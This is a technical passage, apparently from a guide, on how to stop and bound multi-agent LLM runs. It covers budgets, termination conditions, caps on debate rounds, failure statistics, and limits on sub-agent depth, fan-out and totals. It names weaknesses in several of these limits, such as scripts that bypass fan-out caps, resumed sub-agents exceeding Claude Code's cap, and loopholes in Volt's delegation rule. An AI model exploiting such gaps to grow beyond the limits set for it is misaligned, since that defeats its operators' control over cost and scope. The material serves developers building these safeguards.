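where *B* is the budget and *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> are the prices per input and output token. Suppose a run has spent $4.80 of a $5 budget. The next call would read 150,000 tokens at $2 per million and write up to 10,000 at $10 per million, so it could cost $0.30 + $0.10 = $0.40. The code should refuse it, because the total could reach $5.20. A check that only compares $4.80 with $5 would let it through. If several calls run at once, the code also has to set aside the maximum cost of each before it starts, or they could all spend the same remaining money.

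The check also has to cover the whole run. A per-call limit is useful against a single enormous prompt, but it doesn't limit the total. With a limit of $0.50 per call, every call in the example passes, and a thousand such calls cost $400. AgentChat resets its token and time conditions after each run, as it does its message count, so a program that keeps resuming the run has to keep its own total.

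A run with a time limit also needs a timeout on each tool call. AgentChat's `TimeoutTermination` sets a maximum duration, but the team checks it only after an agent responds, so the check never happens if a tool never returns. The run also needs a spending limit, because an agent waiting for a locked file can hold up a run all night at almost no cost, and agents working in parallel can spend a day's allowance in minutes.

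It also helps to keep part of the budget for a final call to report what the agents finished. Otherwise, the run may stop between two related edits with no report of what was done.

### Stop signals from outside

`ExternalTermination` lets another program or a Stop button end an AgentChat run. A person can use it to stop a problem that no rule covers, such as agents working efficiently on the wrong customer's account, but only if they are watching the run. Like AgentChat's other conditions, it takes effect only once the current response is complete.

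`HandoffTermination` stops the run when an agent hands the task to a chosen recipient, such as a user who has to supply a missing password. The model decides whether to hand over the task, so an agent that guesses the missing information instead never triggers this condition.

### Joining conditions

The effect of joining conditions follows from the latest point at which each one can fire. For a cap of ten messages, that point is message 10. For an approval it is infinity, because the approval may never come. Two conditions joined with OR fire by the smaller of the two values, and two joined with AND by the larger:

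- ten messages OR approval: min(10, ∞) = 10
- ten messages AND approval: max(10, ∞) = ∞

An OR is therefore bounded if at least one of its parts is a hard limit, and an AND is bounded only if every part is. This also holds for longer combinations. For example, "(Tests pass AND the reviewer approves) OR ten messages" stops by message 10, and stops earlier only if the tests pass and the reviewer approves.

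Once a condition in AgentChat is met, it stays met until the code resets it, so conditions joined by AND don't have to hold at the same time. A developer might require "approval AND at least six messages" to force the reviewer to look at a second draft. But if the reviewer approves the first draft in message 3, the run stops at message 6 even if the reviewer has since found a serious error. To require approval of the final draft, the developer needs a custom condition that checks only the latest review.

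### How often runs repeat, overrun or stop early

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, provide the most widely used data on these failures. They analysed seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators, and from this they developed MAST, a classification of the ways in which multi-agent systems fail. In the version of October 2025, it has 14 types of failure. Three of them concern stopping:

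| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats steps that it has already completed | 15.7% |
| The agents do not recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
| The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |

Together they account for 34.3% of the failures. The table's 14 percentages add up to about 100 even though one run can contain several failures, so they are shares of failures, and the 15.7% for repeated steps is not the share of runs that repeat steps. The percentages also changed between versions, so *Maat* (2026), which matches safeguards to MAST's failure types, leaves out the rates of individual types.

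A 2026 study by Jha and colleagues still found repetition. It used MAST to describe the failures of agents that investigated IT faults, and its models included Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The agents frequently repeated tool calls, abandoned plans and made syntax errors. These failures took up space in the context window that the agents could have used to search more widely, so they missed evidence.

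*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* argues that failures within a single system often follow a few recurring patterns. The logs of a system's failed runs are therefore a good guide to which stopping tests it needs.

The surrounding code can also cause a run to go on too long or stop too early. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classified problems that developers reported. In one report about AutoGen, "termination on the receiving agent doesn't terminate the program". In another, about Flowise, a chain of agents stopped after the first agent. A better prompt would probably not have fixed either problem.

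In *MAESTRO*, 75.17% of failures were runs that finished without an error message and returned a plausible but unusable response. A program that treats every normal ending as success would accept all of these responses.

Developers who use a model to label logs and measure these rates in their own systems should check a sample by hand before relying on the counts. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of labeling on MAST's data. With a standard prompt, open models reached F1 scores of only 14% to 38%. F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels that it finds. GPT-OSS-120B found less than a tenth of the true labels.

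### A layered recipe

A practical design stops the agent when any one of three conditions is met, namely success, lack of progress or a hard limit, and gives each outcome a name. Macedo uses this design for a loop that raises a program's test coverage, the share of its code that the tests run. The loop ends in success at full coverage, in "no progress" after two rounds without improvement, or in "exhausted" when it reaches a cap on turns. The table adapts this design to an agent that repairs code.

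| Layer | Example | Outcome | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | all tests in a fixed set pass | success | accepts the result |
| Stagnation | two rounds without a new best number of passing tests | stalled | allows one new plan, then passes the task to a person |
| Hard limit | 20 rounds, 60 minutes or $5, whichever comes first | exhausted | saves the work and reports what is missing |

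Two other useful outcomes are "no-op", which means there was nothing to do (for example, all the tests already passed), and "blocked", which means the agent needs information or permission. A crash needs its own label, because neither an error nor an exhausted budget should ever count as success. In Macedo's catalogue, 74% of the loops name their outcomes.

The code should check for success before it checks the hard limit, because an agent may fix the last failing test in round 20, the last round allowed. If the code checked the limit first, it would report a successful run as having run out of rounds. A new plan after a stall should not reset the hard limit, because that would give the run a second budget.

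Recording the outcome and cost of every run makes it easier to adjust the limits. If many runs were still gaining passing tests when they reached the hard limit, it may be too low. If most unsuccessful runs stalled, a higher limit will probably not help. Macedo also suggests dividing the total cost by the number of changes that passed verification. If 100 runs cost $200 and produce 40 such changes, each change costs $5, including the cost of the runs that produced nothing.

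## Choosing the number: what more rounds gain and lose

Experiments that vary conversation length can help a developer decide how high to set a cap. Most study multi-agent debate, where several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The questions have known answers, so researchers can measure accuracy after every round.

A debate round is longer than a group-chat round, which is a single message, because every agent answers once per debate round. If five agents give initial answers and then debate for three rounds, they produce 20 answers. As an AG2 group chat, that debate would need `max_round=21`, because the question also counts as a round.

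### Accuracy after each round of debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran debates between five agents that all used the same small model. They tested two models on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The most frequent answer at the end of a debate won. For comparison, they held a vote on the initial answers with no debate. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every agent could read all the other answers.

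| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the initial answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two debate rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three debate rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five debate rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote did best with both models, and it needed 5 answers per question, compared with 15 for a two-round debate. Accuracy fell as the debates got longer. Much of Qwen's drop in accuracy came from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for two rounds of debate and 67% for three.

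Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model in which an agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose an agent has 3 points for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 3/5. It reads the answer of another agent with the same tally and adds a point for that answer. The other agent's answer is correct with probability 3/5, which raises the first agent's chance of answering correctly to 4/6, and wrong with probability 2/5, which lowers it to 3/6. The average is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, the same as before. Individual agents may change their minds, but a round of debate makes them no more likely to be right on average.

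The tally assumes that correct answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. Debate can still help if the agents recognise a good argument, or if a round brings in new evidence such as a test result. The model also predicts no change on average, so it doesn't explain a drop as large as Qwen's on arithmetic.

Stronger models gave a similar result on two tests. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) combined GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, a single vote and five rounds of answers both reached 99.0%. On MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions, the vote reached 94.4% and the five rounds 93.8%. These tests are too easy to show much about the effect of debate, because models that are already right 99% of the time have almost no room to improve.

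Harder questions leave more room for extra rounds to help. *When Order Matters* (2026) used 50 graduate-level science questions, and in its pilot most of the gains came between rounds 1 and 4. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), agents turned written problems into mathematical optimisation models. One round of debate raised accuracy on a set of complex problems from 54.1% to 79.3%, and later rounds added little. But on a set of industrial problems, the second and third rounds raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.0%.

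A few experiments found gains beyond that. *The Value of Variance* (2026) compared 3, 5 and 10 rounds and found that standard debate gained about 2 to 3 percentage points for every five extra rounds. Going from 5 rounds to 10 doubles the number of answers, so a gain of that size is worthwhile only where errors have serious consequences. *WISE* (2025) found that accuracy on visual puzzles rose steadily with the number of rounds.

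Older studies mostly found that accuracy peaked at two to four rounds, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), but many of them stopped measuring after three or four. Newer work mostly agrees about where the gains end, but it also finds that a vote often does as well, which is a reason to doubt that the gains came from the debate. For questions with a definite answer, I would try a vote first, then one round of debate, then a cap of three or four rounds if accuracy is still rising on a sample of the developer's own questions.

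### Drifting off the problem

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, examined what happens when a debate continues after the agents have agreed. Three agents based on Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different expert role, debated for seven rounds on ten kinds of task. In 99% of debates they first agreed within two rounds, so at least five of the seven rounds took place after that.

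After each round, Becker and colleagues scored the current solution between 0 and 1 and calculated how much the score had changed. They define problem drift as a negative sum of these changes. The intermediate scores cancel out, so the sum equals the last score minus the first.

| Task | Debates that improved | Debates that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| Summarising news | 37.9% | 54.1% |
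| Following precise instructions | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Hard exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.1% | 8.7% |

On all ten tasks, more debates got worse than improved. The high figures for translation and summarising may overstate the harm, because those tasks are scored by similarity to a reference text, and a harmless change of wording can lower the score. On the exam questions, a debate that got worse was one where the agents replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On MMLU-Pro, 8.7% of debates got worse and 4.0% improved, a net loss of 4.7 percentage points.

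Eight people read 170 of the drifting debates to find out why they drifted. The most common problems were lack of progress (35% of cases), poor feedback (26%), and lack of clarity (25%). Most debates that drifted did not recover. An agent that gave advice when a judge model detected drift reduced the number of drifting debates by 31%. Stopping at the first agreement would take less computing, but it would also lose the improvements that some debates made later.

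### Conversations that run for thousands of messages

In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) set a cap of 10,000 iterations to see what agents would do with almost unlimited time. They paired a designer agent, which made suggestions, with a programmer agent, which had to answer only in C code. The researchers asked 12 pairings of seven open models to write "a mathematical game of Fibonacci".

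Four of the twelve pairs had a correct program in the first iteration, and the other eight never produced one. Of the four, a pair made up of two copies of DeepSeek-R1 kept its correct program to the end. The other three lost theirs after 3, 21 and 69 iterations, usually after the designer brought up a related topic, and never recovered it. On these figures, a cap of 3 iterations would have left four pairs with a correct program, a cap of 50 would have left two, and a cap of 100 would have left one.

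The exact numbers won't carry over to other systems, because they come from one vague task and neither agent's instructions explained how to finish. Other systems still risk losing a good result in later rounds, and a cap is a crude way to prevent that. If the code saves every version and returns the best one that passed a check, extra rounds still cost money but can't replace a working program with a broken one.

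Most pairs eventually repeated themselves. In three of them, including the successful one, Basu and colleagues counted more than 7,600 repetitive iterations. The two DeepSeek agents had a correct program but kept exchanging instructions for compiling and running it. Two copies of Gemma 3 encouraged each other and ended with "Goodbye!" and "Farewell!".

Conversations without a task can also settle into a pattern. In tests that Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two copies of the model talked freely in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. They typically moved from questions about consciousness to effusive gratitude and spiritual themes, and some conversations ended in emoji or nearly empty messages. Basu and colleagues' agents, which had a programming task and used other models, mostly ended in repetition. The developer can't predict the pattern from the first few messages.

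### More agents need more turns

A cap that suits two agents may be too low for five. If the code counts messages across the whole team, a cap of 20 gives each of two agents 10 messages but each of five agents only 4. Agents must also use some of those messages to tell each other what they have done.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and total computing. The tasks included web research, financial analysis and software repair. Teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages between the other agents took 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

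The way agents combine their work affects how errors spread. Kim and colleagues found that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 relative to a single agent when agents worked independently and code merged their results, but by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked the results first. More turns are therefore more useful if agents use some of them to check results.

Extra agents did not reliably improve the work. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Teams tended to do worse if a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The 45% threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

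In debates, adding agents may be a better use of computing than adding rounds. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated over more rounds. When the number of agents went from two to six, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 56.6% on mathematics and from 66.6% to 70.2% on mathematics with images. Each figure comes from about 500 questions, so chance could account for differences of this size. The gains fit Choi and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit of debate comes from the vote, since six agents supply more votes.

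### Stopping once the answers have settled

Adaptive stopping ends a debate early when another round is unlikely to change the result. The simplest version stops when no agent has changed its answer since the previous round. *SMADE-IE* (2026) stops if one answer is clearly ahead, or if the estimated probabilities of the answers have barely changed between rounds.

Morandi adapts a statistical test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for deciding when to stop collecting data. After each round, a judge model gives a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents agree. From earlier debates, the developer estimates how often each score occurs when the debate ends in a right answer, *f*<sub>1</sub>(*s*), and when it ends in a wrong one, *f*<sub>0</sub>(*s*). The code adds up the evidence over *R* rounds:

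Λ<sub>*R*</sub> = Σ log( *f*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>*r*</sub>) / *f*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>*r*</sub>) )

For a target error rate of 5% in each direction, the debate stops when the total reaches log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which counts as a useful consensus, or −2.94, which counts as a failure to reach one. Between those values it continues, up to a hard limit of eight rounds. With the score distributions from one of Morandi's simulations, a score of 0.6 in the first round adds about 0.9 and 0.7 in the second adds about 2.1. The total is then about 3.0, so the debate stops.

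| Test | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | single vote | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K | five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | adaptive stopping | 97.0% | 4.06 |
| MMLU | single vote | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU | adaptive stopping | 94.2% | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, adaptive stopping used 73% fewer calls than five rounds and was two percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be chance. It still used more calls than the single vote, which was at least as accurate. On MMLU, adaptive stopping more than doubled the calls because 99.5% of the debates ran to the hard limit. The agents agreed confidently whether or not they were right, and the fitted average score was slightly higher for wrong answers (0.95) than for right ones (0.93).

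The estimates behind these results rest on little data. Morandi fitted the scores on 40 separate questions per test. If accuracy on those questions was similar, the fit used only two or three wrong answers from MMLU and probably at most one from GSM8K. A developer should calibrate on harder questions, or on enough questions to collect a few dozen failures.

Agreement is a weak sign of correctness in other debates too. Li, Duan and colleagues examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65% of the failures to agents reinforcing each other's mistakes. In another 17%, a correct answer came up but wasn't selected as the final answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to decide both when to stop and which answer to accept. On a set of school mathematics problems, debates scored 79.4% when the model only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, and 83.8% when the model made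 both decisions. Some of the gain that looks like better timing may come from better selection.

### Tasks that need a high cap

Debating agents usually work with the same information throughout, while a coding agent can learn something new on every pass by reading another file or seeing another test result. A cap of three or four rounds, which suits a debate, would stop most coding tasks before the first useful edit.

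*UserSWE* (2026) tests coding agents in conversations with users whose behaviour changes. Each exchange with the user counts as one turn. Among the four leading agents, GPT-6 Astra had solved the fewest tasks through the third turn but the most by the eighth, when the four had solved between 76.4% and 81.9% of tasks. A developer who compared the four under a cap of three turns would have ranked Astra last.

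A turn cap can also end work that the budget would have allowed. *CodeClash* (2025) gave agents at most 30 turns and $1 for each round of editing. The agents almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often used all 30 turns. If those runs were still making progress, a higher turn cap would have let them continue within the same $1 budget.

The mismatch is worse for tasks that take hours. Suppose a migration from one database to another needs 300 model calls. The default cap of 10 turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK would end the run after about 3% of the work. For such a task, the developer can set the turn cap in the hundreds and rely on a budget and a no-progress test to stop most bad runs earlier.

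### Setting a cap from logged runs

Developers can choose a cap most reliably from logs of their own runs. They can record how many turns each successful run takes and set the cap somewhat above a high percentile, such as the 95th, which is the number of turns within which 95% of those runs finished. They can then review the runs that reach the cap.

The first log needs a generous cap. Under a cap of 20, every success in the log will have taken 20 turns or fewer, so the percentile will seem to confirm that cap. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) allowed 40 turns for a task that a reference solution completes in about 6 to 8 steps. Claude finished in 3 to 9 turns and GPT-4.1 in 3 to 28, so the cap never cut off a run. A cap of 10 based only on Claude's runs would have cut off GPT-4.1's longest runs, so each model needs its own log.

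The log also needs enough successful runs. With only 20, there is a 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 36% chance that even the longest is shorter than the true 95th percentile. With 59, the chance is just under 5%.

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer runs an agent on 200 typical tasks with a cap of 100 turns. It succeeds on 160 and reaches the cap on the other 40. Of the 160 successes, 152 finish within 30 turns, so the 95th percentile is 30. The table shows what higher caps would add.

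| Change of cap | Extra successes | Extra turns, at most | Turns per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | 5 | 48 runs × 10 = 480 | 96 |
| 40 to 60 | 2 | 43 runs × 20 = 860 | 430 |
| 60 to 100 | 1 | 41 runs × 40 = 1,640 | 1,640 |

At 5 cents a turn, the extra successes cost at most $4.80, $21.50 and $82 each. If a completed task is worth $20 to the developer, a cap of 40 is the best of these choices. Later turns cost more, which makes the higher caps even less attractive.

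A cap of 40 turns would stop 43 of the 200 runs before they finish. The developer can resume ten of them with another 40 turns. If several then succeed, the cap is too low, or this kind of task needs its own cap. Morandi suggests sampling 1% of capped debates for such a review, which is enough for a service with many thousands of runs but would be less than one run here.

This method needs a success test, because without one the developer can't tell from the log whether a run finished the task or just stopped. For an essay or a design, people can rate the draft after each round on a small sample of tasks, without knowing which round it came from. The developer can then set the cap at the round where the ratings stop rising.

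## Limiting how many sub-agents can be created

An agent starts a sub-agent with a tool call, the same way it starts a web search. The model writes a task description, and the surrounding code puts it into a new prompt, runs a separate agent loop on that prompt, and returns the final output to the agent that made the call. Nothing in this procedure limits how many sub-agents an agent can start, or stops those sub-agents from starting their own.

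A developer can limit the depth of the agent tree, its fan-out (the number of sub-agents that one agent starts), the number of agents running at once, or the total number ever created, or can give the whole tree a shared budget. A limit on depth, fan-out or the number running at once does not cap the total by itself.

### Why products allow sub-agents

Sub-agents give each part of a job a fresh context window. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a new sub-agent works from the main agent's summary of the task and does not see the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has read. Anthropic recommends sub-agents for work with bulky output, such as running tests or reading logs, because that output stays out of the main agent's context. Claude Code also has forks, sub-agents that inherit the whole conversation. A fork costs less than a fresh sub-agent when the task needs that background,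 because the provider can reuse its computation on the shared text.

Sub-agents can also work in parallel. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent creates several sub-agents that investigate different aspects of a question at the same time.

This approach suits jobs made up of many small, independent items. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) tested it on questions about documents of up to 4 million tokens, one of which contained 1,772 labelled entries. The first agent wrote a script that started sub-agents to read the entries, and then combined their answers. With GPT-5, this method scored 81.4%. An earlier study reported 71.8% for OpenAI's Codex with the same model. Lumer and Paul did not measure the added cost.

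The case for sub-agents is weaker for ordinary coding. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that parallel sub-agents scored slightly higher than a single agent but cost several times as much. With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence of instructions brought the single agent's score closer to the team's at a fraction of the team's cost. Sub-agents did better on three hard tasks where both set-ups could use up to 20 hours of agent time. At equal cost, they overtook the single agent late in the run unless their code broke. A developer probably loses little by setting tight limits for everyday coding, but may have to relax them for very long jobs.

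### Depth and fan-out

Suppose every agent starts *b* sub-agents, down to depth *d*. The levels of the tree hold 1, *b*, *b*<sup>2</sup> and so on up to *b*<sup>*d*</sup> agents. If *b* is greater than 1, the total is

*N* = (*b*<sup>*d*+1</sup> − 1)/(*b* − 1)

If every agent above the lowest level creates five sub-agents, a tree of depth 3 has (5<sup>4</sup> − 1)/4 = 156 agents, including the first agent, and a tree of depth 5 has (5<sup>6</sup> − 1)/4 = 3,906.

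| Sub-agents per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 | 3,368,421 |

The lowest level holds most of the agents. At a fan-out of 5 and depth 5, it has 3,125 of the 3,906. Lowering the depth limit by one removes that level and leaves 781 agents, a fifth of the total. Lowering the fan-out from 5 to 4 instead would leave 1,365.

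Limiting only depth or only fan-out doesn't cap the total number of sub-agents. With only a depth limit of 1, an agent can start 10,000 sub-agents directly. With only a fan-out limit of 1, an agent can pass its whole task to a sub-agent, which can pass it to another, and so on without end.

To enforce a depth limit, the code stores each agent's depth and gives every new sub-agent its parent's depth plus one. The model shouldn't supply this number, because it could make a mistake. At the limit, Claude Code removes the tool for starting sub-agents, so the sub-agent has to do the work itself. A fork at the limit still has the tool in its list, but calling it returns an error. Removing the tool is better where possible, because the model then doesn't waste calls that the code will refuse.

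A fan-out limit has to cover every way of starting an agent. In Lumer and Paul's system, an agent can start sub-agents through ordinary tool calls, and the model provider limits the number of these calls per turn. But the agent can also write and run a script, which avoids this limit and can start thousands of sub-agents from a single tool call. The depth limit is 3 by default, and each sub-agent can write its own script. If every agent started 1,772 sub-agents, the third level alone would hold more than 5 billion. A real document would run out of entries long before then, but the depth limit alone would allow that many. The developer can apply the fan-out limit to both methods by counting agents in the code that creates them, which tool calls and scripts both have to use.

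### The number running at once and the total

A cap on the number of agents running at once limits how fast the tree grows. It doesn't limit the total, because a new agent can start whenever an old one finishes. If *C* agents can run at once and each runs for at least *m* minutes, the system can start at most

*C* × (*T*/*m* + 1)

agents in *T* minutes. With 20 running at once and at least 2 minutes each, that is 4,820 agents in an eight-hour day. Without the cap, a tree in which every agent starts five others within 2 minutes would have 19,531 agents after 12 minutes. The cap turns this explosive growth into steady growth, which gives a person more time to notice it, but the total still rises until something else ends the run.

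A time limit on each sub-agent does not reduce the total either, because it sets the longest time an agent can run, and the formula depends on the shortest. When a sub-agent times out, another can take its place.

The developer also has to decide how the code handles requests above the cap. If the code queues them, the agents can block each other. For example, if eight agents fill all eight places, and each requests a sub-agent and waits for its result, no place becomes free and none of the sub-agents can start. The code can avoid this by releasing an agent's place while the agent waits, or by returning an error instead of queuing the request. Claude Code returns an error with an instruction not to retry, and the model can then do the work itself or wait for other agents to finish.

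A higher cap may not make the work much faster. If three sub-agents take 5, 5 and 20 minutes, they need 30 minutes in sequence and 20 in parallel, so running them in parallel is 1.5 times as fast. Splitting the two short jobs further would save nothing, because the longest job would still take 20 minutes. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct groups of sub-agents, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

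A cap on the total number of sub-agents is the most direct way to keep the number of agents finite. The code adds one to a counter whenever any agent in the tree starts a sub-agent, refuses further requests once the counter reaches the cap, and never lowers the counter when a sub-agent finishes. It has to check and raise the counter in a single step. Otherwise, with a cap of 50 and the counter at 49, two agents could both pass the check and each start a sub-agent, for a total of 51.

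With a single counter, the first branch of the tree to create sub-agents can use up the whole allowance. The code can instead divide the allowance when an agent delegates. Under a cap of 50 sub-agents, for example, the first agent might start four and let each of them create up to 11 more below it. That makes at most 48, and no branch can use another's share. This also works when the agents run on different machines and cannot easily share a counter.

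A cap on the total number of sub-agents doesn't limit how much each one does. It also doesn't stop an agent from repeatedly resuming the same sub-agent instead of starting a new one, so the tree of agents still needs a budget.

### Settings in Claude Code and OpenClaw

Products choose different limits and change them often. Claude Code originally barred sub-agents from starting others. It allowed five levels in June 2026, and by November the default was three. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, had a default depth of five in September, with at most five active sub-agents per agent (*Nested sub-agents and authentication*).

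| Limit | Claude Code, November 2026 | OpenClaw, September to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 by default | 5 by default, which is also the maximum |
| Active sub-agents per agent | none listed | 5 by default, up to 20 |
| Running at once | 20 per session by default | 8 by default; the scope changed between copies |
| Total created | no limit | none listed |
| Time per sub-agent | none listed | 900 seconds in the sample settings |

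OpenClaw's September documentation describes the cap of eight as global, so at most eight sub-agents could run across the whole installation. The October documentation describes it as a cap on each agent that starts sub-agents, and adds that a nested agent's sub-agents do not count toward the main agent's limit. The October wording is more recent and more specific, so it is safer to rely on.

If the cap of eight applies to each agent, it never takes effect, because each agent reaches the default limit of five active sub-agents first. A full tree could then have 3,905 active sub-agents instead of eight. The limit of five also counts only active sub-agents, so new ones can replace those that finish. OpenClaw's sample settings lower the depth to 2, which would allow 30 active sub-agents. The highest permitted values, 20 sub-agents per agent and a depth of 5, would allow over 3 million.

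Claude Code's cap of 20 sub-agents does not apply in a mode called ultracode or to forks that the user starts. A resumed sub-agent counts toward the cap, but Claude Code does not check the cap before resuming it, so the number can go above 20. The developer can also limit how many turns a sub-agent takes, but the main agent can resume the sub-agent after it reaches that limit.

Some features that start many agents have their own limits. In a workflow, a script directs the agents, so the model does not have to decide each step. According to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code can delegate to at most a thousand copies of itself in a single run. Anthropic's smaller `/batch` feature splits a large code change among 5 to 30 sub-agents. A user who knows only the cap of 20 could greatly underestimate how many agents a run may involve.

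An individual sub-agent can have a stricter limit than the rest of the tree. In Claude Code, a reviewer sub-agent can't delegate at any depth if its tool list omits the tool for starting agents. A list of permitted sub-agent types restricts only the main agent. Claude Code ignores such a list in a sub-agent's definition and lets that sub-agent start any type.

### Delegating strictly less work

A depth limit can stop a useful division of labour as easily as a useless one. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) propose a rule meant to make the limit unnecessary. LCM, short for Lossless Context Management, is a way of storing and summarising an agent's history, which they built into a coding agent named Volt. The rule is meant to stop a sub-agent from handing its entire task to another sub-agent with the same prompt, which could then do the same, without any agent ever starting the work.

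Before a sub-agent in Volt can start another, it has to declare which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will keep. If it can't name anything to keep, the code rejects the request with an instruction to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that every delegation therefore hands over strictly less work than the delegating agent had, so the chain of delegation must end.

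The argument relies on well-founded recursion, which says that a procedure that calls itself must stop if each call lowers some quantity that cannot keep falling forever. Requiring each agent to pass on "strictly less" work than it received therefore guarantees an end only if the amount of work has a smallest step, as whole numbers do. If a task contains 10 files and each agent passes on at least one file fewer than it received, the chain can continue for at most nine delegations before an agent has a single file left. If the amount of work can be any fraction, it can go from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on without reaching zero.

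Volt's rule doesn't measure the work in steps. The declaration is text that the model writes, and Ehrlich and Blackman describe no measure that would let the code compare one level with the next. A sub-agent could hand over the whole task and declare that it will keep the job of "checking the result". The next sub-agent could do the same. The checking that each one keeps exists only because of the delegation, so the original task never gets smaller.

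The rule also exempts the main agent, read-only agents that cannot start others, and requests for two or more parallel sub-agents. The exemption for read-only agents is harmless. Ehrlich and Blackman justify the exemption for parallel requests by saying that these create siblings instead of a nested chain. But if those siblings can make parallel requests too, the tree can keep growing deeper without any check. An agent could also avoid the rule by requesting two sub-agents and giving one the entire task and the other something trivial.

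Volt has another tool that starts one sub-agent for each item in a list, and those sub-agents can use the same tool. Ehrlich and Blackman have not seen it recurse endlessly, and they suggest this is because each level works on a smaller unit. They also saw no runaway delegation in their tests, but those tests involved computing totals over long texts, which Volt mostly did with a single model call per item. Such calls cannot start agents, so the tests provide little evidence about vague coding tasks in which agents delegate to each other for hours.

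A developer can turn the idea into a real limit if the task has countable parts, such as files or failing tests. The code gives the first agent a list of *n* items. Every agent must keep at least one item for itself and may divide the rest among its sub-agents, as long as no two receive the same item. Since each agent keeps an item that no other agent has, the tree can contain at most *n* agents, whatever its shape. A task with 40 files could use at most 40 agents. If an agent fails and the code reassigns its item to a new agent, that agent adds one to the limit, so the code must also cap the number of reassignments.

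### A budget that the tree shares

Computing and money provide the measure that Volt's rule lacks. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon that gives each agent an allowance of fuel, counted in model calls. A parent lends part of its own fuel to each sub-agent, and the code blocks any loan larger than what the parent has left. If an agent with 100 calls lends 30 to each of three sub-agents, it keeps 10, and each sub-agent can lend only from its 30. Every agent needs at least one call to act, so if spent calls are never returned, at most 100 agents can ever act, even with no limit on depth or fan-out.

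The condition about spent calls matters because, in L3M, a sub-agent's loan returns to the parent when the sub-agent retires. If a sub-agent borrows 30 calls and uses 25, the parent should get back only 5. If it got back all 30, it could lend them to one sub-agent after another, and the total number of calls would have no limit.

L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about its own programs. Eisenach and colleagues prove that the agents below a parent cannot use more than the parent's budget, but the proof covers only a single batch of loans. They say later loans and returns need a further proof. They also warn that if nobody sets an amount of fuel for a session, only the provider's bill limits it.

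In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) apply the same principle to several resources at once, including tokens, web searches and time. Under their conservation rule, the sub-agents' budgets can add up to no more than the parent's budget. They suggest holding back 10 to 15% for coordination and unexpected usage. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three sub-agents, each could receive 30,000. If one finishes after using 20,000, its remaining 10,000 returns to the shared pool, which then holds 20,000.

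Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 topics with three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a reporter) and found no violations, meaning that the code never handed out more than the total budget. But an agent could exceed its share, because the code counted its tokens only after each call. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the code stopped it.

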